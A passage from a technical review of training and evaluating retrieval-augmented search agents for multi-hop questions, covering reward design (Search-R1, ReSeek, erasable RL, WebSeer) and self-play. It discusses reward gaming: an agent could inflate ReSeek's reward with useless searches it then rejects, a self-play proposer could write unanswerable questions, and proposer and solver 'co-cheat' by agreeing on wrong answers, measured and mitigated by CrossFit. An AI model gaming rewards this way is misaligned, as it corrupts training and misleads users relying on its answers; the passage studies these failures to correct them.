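Sengupta and Wang found the opposite, that the model did better when it could see its first guess. The results may differ because the models had different amounts of evidence. Sengupta and Wang's method has only one round of searching, so a guess can fill gaps in what the model retrieved. Diehl and Lim's agents had usually read everything they needed, so an earlier answer had less to add and could still mislead the model.

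Diehl and Lim also tried revising conclusions whose supporting claims had changed, much as ReTree does. This version had a lower F1 than the standard one in five of six comparisons. The revisions don't seem to be the cause, because scores were mostly similar when the system made the same extra calls but discarded the changes. The final call doesn't use the agent's conclusions, so correcting them can help only by changing what the agent reads next.

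Generating the answer again rarely helps when the agent hasn't read the evidence it needs. In the main test, 2,758 answers didn't exactly match the gold answer, and 1,248 of them (45%) came from runs that had missed at least one necessary paragraph. Repeating the final call with the same text corrected 1.4% of these 1,248 answers. Adding the missing paragraphs corrected 26.8%, and letting the model choose up to two more paragraphs corrected 13.9%.

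Diehl and Lim also offered the model the extra reading on all 6,000 questions, whether or not its first answer was right. This gained 211 exact matches and lost 83, and it took 37% more model calls. About half of the model's requests for more reading came when it had already read everything it needed.

In the *Saddle Rash* run, the stored text would be Small's biography, which doesn't identify the show's creator. The final call would no longer include the agent's mistaken reasoning, but it would use the same model with the same false memory. Unless the model detected the missing information and searched again, it could easily give Small's birth date again.

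## Training agents to correct themselves

Reinforcement learning aims to train the model to make fewer errors or notice more of those it makes. The model attempts many questions, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. What the agent learns therefore depends on the scoring criteria.

### Rewarding only the final answer

Search-R1 (2025), which appears in many of the comparisons above, learns from a reward for its final answer. In *Erase to Improve*, Wang and colleagues write its training objective as:

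$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

$x$ is the question, $y$ is the run, and $r$ is the reward, which depends only on how well the final answer matches the gold answer. The second term measures how far the model $\pi_\theta$ has moved from its starting version $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily this is penalized. Retrieved passages stay in the model's input but are left out of the training loss, so the model doesn't learn to imitate its search results.

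Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to turn rewards into adjustments, runs the model several times on the same question. It compares each run's reward $R_i$ with the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If $A_i$ is positive, training makes everything the model wrote in that run more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. The table shows four invented runs on the *Saddle Rash* question, with a reward of 1 for the right date and 0 for any other.

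| What the agent does | Reward | $A_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for the creator, finds Bouchard, then finds Bouchard's birth date | 1 | +1 |
| Finds nothing useful and recalls the right date | 1 | +1 |
| Searches for the creator, finds Bouchard, then gives the skater's birth date | 0 | −1 |
| Searches for Brendon Small and gives Small's birth date | 0 | −1 |

The search for the creator was a good step in both runs that used it, but training encourages it in one and discourages it in the other. Over thousands of questions, training should encourage good searches more than it discourages them, because they lead to right answers more often. This takes many runs, and few runs on hard questions are useful. If the model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, there is a 66% chance that all four runs fail. Every reward then equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question.

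An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to estimate how well a run is going, so it can give different steps different credit. But that network also learns only from final answers.

An answer that the model happens to recall correctly receives the same reward as one supported by retrieved evidence. A user who only wants the date is no worse off, but the training doesn't teach the model to favor answers it can support, and the next answer it recalls may be wrong.

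This reward also discourages abstention. Answering "Unknown" always scores zero, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average. That probably helps explain why Search-R1 almost never abstained when its searches failed. Subtracting a point for a wrong answer, as Pham and Tran do, would give the agent a reason to abstain when it is unsure.

### Rewarding sound judgements of the evidence

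*ReSeek* adds a step after each search in which the agent writes "Yes" or "No" to say whether the results are useful. If they are useful and complete, the agent answers. If they are useful but incomplete, it searches again. If they are useless, it must search again instead of answering. Useless results stay in the record with their label so the agent can see what it has already tried.

During training, the agent judges whether search results are useful by answering "Yes" or "No". A separate model scores how closely the results match the gold answer. If the score is above 0.7, "Yes" is correct; otherwise, "No" is correct. The agent receives a reward of 0.3 for a correct judgement, −0.3 for rejecting useful results and −0.6 for accepting useless ones. It also receives a reward of 1 if its final answer exactly matches the gold answer.

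The larger penalty makes the agent cautious. If it thinks the results are useful with probability $p$, its expected rewards for the two judgements are:

$$\text{Yes: } 0.3p - 0.6(1-p) = 0.9p - 0.6, \qquad \text{No: } -0.3p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 - 0.6p$$

Answering "yes" is better only when $p$ is above 0.6. The formula also adds 0.3 to the reward for each useless search that the agent correctly rejects, so an agent could in principle raise its reward by running useless searches and rejecting them.

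A more serious problem for multi-hop questions is that the score compares the results with the final answer. A passage that names Bouchard as the creator of *Saddle Rash* has little similarity to the answer "October 10, 1969", so training may penalise the agent for calling the passage useful. *ReSeek* acknowledges this weakness for long chains and suggests scoring each step against its own gold evidence.

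The results fit that concern. The table compares three versions of the 3-billion-parameter agent by exact match.

| Benchmark | Final-answer reward only | With the judging step | With rewards for judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 34.1% | 37.0% | 41.5% |
| TriviaQA | 54.5% | 55.0% | 55.3% |
| PopQA | 37.8% | 40.5% | 43.4% |
| HotpotQA | 32.4% | 32.4% | 32.8% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.9% | 29.3% | 29.8% |
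| MuSiQue | 10.3% | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| Bamboogle | 26.4% | 27.5% | 30.4% |

From the first version to the last, scores rose by an average of 4.6 points on the three single-hop sets and 0.6 on the four multi-hop sets. Most of the multi-hop gain came from Bamboogle, where 4 points equal five of the 125 questions. The larger, 7-billion-parameter agent did better. It scored 1.9 points higher than Search-R1 on HotpotQA and 3.9 higher on MuSiQue, but 3.2 lower on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

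Training seems to matter more than the instruction to judge. When the researchers gave the larger Search-R1 the judging prompt without further training, its average changed by less than a point, while the trained agent's average rose by 3.5 points.

*ReSeek* also classifies 40% to 50% of the agent's judgements as helpful and fewer than 25% as harmful. These figures don't measure how often the agent corrects itself, because "helpful" includes approving good results, which corrects nothing, and "harmful" covers only cases in which the agent approved the results and then answered wrongly.

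### Deleting bad steps during training

Erasable Reinforcement Learning, a method from Wang and colleagues, scores each step against the gold evidence for the whole chain and deletes low-scoring steps so that the model can try them again.

The reward for a search depends on how much new gold evidence it finds. Suppose that a question has $n$ gold documents. For gold document $i$, let $c_{i,t}$ be its closest match among the results of search $t$, measured by shared words with rare words counting more, and let $b_{i,t-1}$ be its closest match in any earlier search. If $P_t$ is the share of the new results that the agent had already retrieved, then:

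$$R^{\text{search}}_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(c_{i,t} - b_{i,t-1},\, 0) - P_t$$

The reward for a sub-answer uses $m$ gold sub-answers in the same way. With $f_{i,t}$ as the F1 between the new sub-answer and gold sub-answer $i$, and $u_{i,t-1}$ as the best earlier F1 for that gold sub-answer:

$$R^{\text{sub}}_t = \frac{1}{m}\max_i\, \max(f_{i,t} - u_{i,t-1},\, 0), \qquad R^{\text{answer}} = \frac{\text{EM} + \text{F1}}{2}$$

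The *Saddle Rash* question has two gold sub-answers, "Loren Bouchard" and the birth date. Answering "Loren Bouchard" earns 1/2, while "Brendon Small" earns zero because it shares no words with either. The error can also lower the search reward. If Small's biography has a similarity of 0.1 to the page about the show and 0.2 to the page about Bouchard (both numbers invented), the search that found it earns only 0.15.

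There are three deletion rules, with a threshold $\alpha$ for single steps and $\beta$ for the opening plan:

1. **Sub-answer.** If its reward is at or below $\alpha$, the system deletes the sub-answer, the observation that led to it and the rest of that round. The agent then interprets the same search results again.
2. **Later search.** If its reward is at or below $\alpha$, the system deletes the query but keeps the observation and sub-answer before it. In one example, an agent looking for the writer of *The Road to Omaha* searched for its "actor". After the deletion it searched for the "author" and found Robert Ludlum.
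3. **First search.** If its reward is at or below $\beta$, the system deletes everything after the question. One agent had to name the spouse of the winner of the popular vote in the 2000 US election, but planned to look up the winner of the electoral vote. After the reset it looked up the popular vote, found Al Gore and answered Tipper Gore.

The thresholds need to be set carefully because a perfect sub-answer scores at most $1/m$. With four gold sub-answers, that maximum is 0.25, so a threshold of 0.3, one of the values tested, would delete even a perfect sub-answer. This may partly explain why scores fell as the sub-answer threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.3. Performance was more sensitive to the search threshold, dropping sharply at 0.2, but barely changed across the three values tried for $\beta$.

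The table gives F1 for a 3-billion-parameter model that searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The version in the second row presumably keeps the rewards for individual steps, though the paper labels it only as the base version.

| Training | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, final-answer reward only | 37.2 | 32.2 | 19.2 | 31.3 |
| No deletions | 41.8 | 38.0 | 27.5 | 48.6 |
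| First-search deletions only | 45.1 | 41.0 | 29.7 | 52.5 |
| Later-search deletions only | 46.8 | 42.6 | 30.8 | 54.4 |
| Sub-answer deletions only | 48.9 | 44.5 | 32.2 | 56.9 |
| All three deletions | 54.8 | 49.9 | 34.5 | 52.9 |

On average, F1 rose by 9 points from the first row to the second and by another 9 with all three deletions. If the second row includes the step rewards, they helped about as much as the deletions. Sub-answer deletions helped most, which fits the view that an agent should correct a false conclusion before it bases a search on it.

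The best 3-billion-parameter version of the method also beat the best result from earlier agents by about 11.5 F1 points, averaged over the four benchmarks with both Wikipedia and Google search. For 7-billion-parameter models, the gain was about 6 points. The 3-billion-parameter figure agrees with the 11.56 in the paper's abstract, so the 1.56 in the introduction of an earlier version is a misprint.

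### What remains at test time

The deletion rules need gold documents and gold sub-answers, which an agent doesn't have when it answers a real question. The published paper doesn't say whether deletion continues during testing. It probably stops when training ends, since the paper's studies of thresholds and numbers of retries describe training, and the agent's prompt offers no way to delete a step. If deletion continued, the agent would benefit from the gold answers during the test, and its scores would not be comparable with those of other agents.

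The benchmark gains probably come from better first attempts. Once a mistake is deleted from the record, the model practises continuing from good steps. It gets little practice at recognising its own mistake several steps later, as it would need to in use. Wang and colleagues report that the method corrected 2.0% of planning errors, 6.5% of retrieval failures and 9.6% of reasoning errors. They don't explain how they counted these, but the rates are low for a method meant to correct errors.

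He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WebSeer*, keep the mistakes in the training examples. Their model answers a question, then checks its own answer under a different prompt, using the same search tools. If the check wrongly approves or rejects the answer, they repeat the check, and they drop the question if every check is wrong. If the check correctly rejects the answer, the model tries again with the rejected answer and the check still in its input. The finished examples therefore include wrong answers that the model found and replaced.

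A second stage uses reinforcement learning. The agent may submit up to 20 answers to a question, and after each one it learns the F1 score. If it finishes with a score of $r$ after $T$ submissions, its reward for correctness is:

$$R = r\,\alpha^T$$

Here $\alpha$ is a discount of at most 1, unrelated to the deletion threshold. If $\alpha$ were 0.9, a value chosen only for illustration, a right answer would earn 0.90 on the first submission and 0.73 on the third, so the agent gains from correcting itself but gains more from being right the first time. This stage also uses the gold answer to signal to the agent when it is wrong. At test time the agent gets no such signal and can submit only one answer, so it has to use the checking it learned in the first stage.

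### Training the choice between memory and search

None of these rewards directly trains an agent to answer from memory when it knows the answer and to search when it doesn't. A simple way to do so would be to subtract a small penalty from the reward for each search. With a penalty of 0.1, a search would increase the expected reward only if it raised the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points, which is more than the average gain that Ning and colleagues measured. An agent that can't tell which questions benefit most from searching would then get the highest reward by never searching. Ning and colleagues' predictors could barely distinguish these questions from the others, so a search penalty might mainly teach an agent to search less.

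Wang and colleagues' R-Search (2025) uses several rewards to train a model to decide when to retrieve and when to reason. In their tests on HotpotQA with Wikipedia, R-Search scored 32.9% exact match with a 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 30.4% for Search-R1. With a 7-billion-parameter model, R-Search scored 39.1% and Search-R1 scored 39.4%. These scores don't separate missed corrections from mistaken overrides, so R-Search could have reduced one and increased the other.

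After deciding to search, the agent must also decide whether to believe what it finds. A final-answer reward could teach this, but only with suitable training questions. Suppose that when its memory conflicts with the retrieved passages, an agent can pick the right source 70% of the time, whichever source is right. If the passages are right in 90% of the training conflicts, always following them earns an average reward of 0.9, while using judgement earns 0.7. Training then favours an agent that never trusts its memory over the passages, which makes mistaken overrides more likely. If the passages are right in only half of the conflicts, always following them earns 0.5, so training favours using judgement, which still earns 0.7.

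Training on ordinary Wikipedia questions is probably closer to the first case. A remedy would be to train on conflicts of both kinds and measure both errors afterward. SPARK comes closest to this among the methods discussed here, because it apparently improved on one kind of conflict without getting worse on the other. But it works on passages the model has already received, and doesn't decide whether to search.

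### When agents write their own training questions

Gold answers are expensive to collect, and gold sub-answers are even more expensive. In *self-play*, a model instead writes its own training questions. One copy of the model, the *proposer*, reads source documents and writes questions with answers. Another copy, the *solver*, tries to answer the questions by searching.

The proposer could win by writing unanswerable questions. *Search Self-play* (2025) guards against this by giving the solver the proposer's search results and checking that it can answer from those. Dr. Zero, another self-play system, instead rewards the proposer for questions that the solver sometimes gets right. *SearchMaster* (2026) objects that the solver's success rate doesn't show whether a question needs multi-step search or only a shallow lookup.

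A worse problem arises when the proposer's answer is wrong. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *False Frontiers*, studied this in Dr. Zero, where the solver tries each question five times. If $k$ of its answers match the proposer's, the proposer earns:

$$f(k) = \frac{5-k}{4} \quad \text{for } 0 < k < 5, \qquad f(0) = f(5) = 0$$

Suppose the proposer misreads a page and writes that Brendon Small created *Saddle Rash*. If the solver never agrees, the question earns no reward. But once the solver has trained on that answer, it may give the same answer to a later question from the same page. A single match then earns the maximum reward of 1, because the question looks hard but solvable. The proposer learns to write more questions like it, and the solver trains on them.

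Chen and colleagues call this *co-cheating*, without implying that the two copies intend it. They measure it by *false agreement*, the share of all answer pairs in which the proposer and solver give the same wrong answer. After training, they used GPT-6 Astra to check the saved answers against the source documents, which settled about 86% of cases. False agreement rose from 0.4% in the first round to 6.1% in the third for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 0.3% to 8.8% for a 9-billion-parameter one.

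Their main remedy, CrossFit, divides the source documents into two groups, A and B. One extra solver trains only on questions from A and scores new questions from B, and a second does the reverse. These scores determine the proposer's reward, while the main solver still trains on everything. A solver that never trained on questions from the *Saddle Rash* page can't have learned the mistake there, so its scores are less likely to reward the proposer for repeating the mistake.

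The table compares CrossFit with a more obvious remedy, in which the model answers each new question three times with the source document and three times without it. The system keeps the question only if the two majority answers agree. Accuracy is averaged over seven benchmarks, and an answer is correct if it contains the gold answer.

| Method | False agreement, 4B | False agreement, 9B | Accuracy, 4B | Accuracy, 9B |
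|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 6.1% | 8.8% | 40.0% | 42.8% |
| Checking each question | 5.7% | 7.2% | 40.7% | 43.6% |
| CrossFit | 3.0% | 3.7% | 48.8% | 51.2% |
| Both | 2.0% | 1.7% | 49.1% | 51.5% |

Checking helped little because the six answers came from the same model and could share its errors. Checking also raised the reserved computing time by about 90%, compared with 72% to 79% for CrossFit.

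The questions have to be split by document. Chen and colleagues tested this by scoring the same 3,000 saved questions with differently trained solvers. Ordinary scoring gave false agreement of 5.8% and 7.3% for the two model sizes. Splitting the questions at random lowered it only to 5.0% and 6.2%, because questions from one document could land in both groups. Splitting by document lowered it to 0.4% and 0.1%. Adding a second solver trained on the same documents didn't help, so the benefit comes from using a solver that hasn't trained on the question's document.

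The reason accuracy rose so much is less clear. CrossFit raised accuracy by more than 8 points but reduced false agreement by 3 to 5, so a better selection of training questions may have contributed. Between 15% and 18% of the proposer's answers were still wrong, and the solver more often lost credit for a right answer because the proposer's answer was wrong.

CrossFit can't remove an error the model had before self-play began. If the original model already recalls Small, both extra solvers may recall Small too and agree with the proposer's mistake. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models that learn from running programs, which is that outside feedback corrects only the errors it can contradict. Likewise, a search agent's false memory can be corrected only if a document or a gold answer contradicts it.

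### From Wikipedia to the open web

Most of these agents train on questions written from Wikipedia and search an old copy of it. The ReSeek agent scored higher with Google on the same questions, which shows that it can use a better search engine, but not that it learned to handle the web's less reliable pages.

He et al. provide a better test because they trained WebSeer with searches restricted to Wikipedia, then tested it with both Wikipedia and open-web search. The table compares WebSeer with a Qwen2.5 model of the same size (14 billion parameters) that had tools but not this training. A language model judged the answers.

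| Questions and search | Qwen2.5 with tools | WebSeer | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four familiar benchmarks, Wikipedia | 72.4% | 78.9% | 6.5 |
| Four familiar benchmarks, open web | 77.2% | 82.6% | 5.4 |
| Three other benchmarks, Wikipedia | 49.3% | 59.1% | 9.8 |
| Three other benchmarks, open web | 51.6% | 57.7% | 6.1 |

Much of the gain carried over to web search, though it was smaller there in both comparisons. WebSeer also led on three harder benchmarks with web search, by 9.9 points on FanOutQA, 3.4 on FRAMES and 4.3 on SimpleQA. Its much larger lead over Search-R1 on those benchmarks is weaker evidence, because Search-R1 could search only a local copy of Wikipedia.

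Even these tests mostly ask for facts that reliable pages state correctly, so an agent can score well by finding such a page and relying on it. Relying on a page is risky when it may be outdated or planted, as in Shah and Ozgur's test with a single false article. An agent is unlikely to learn to reject such an article if the pages it retrieves in training are nearly always right.
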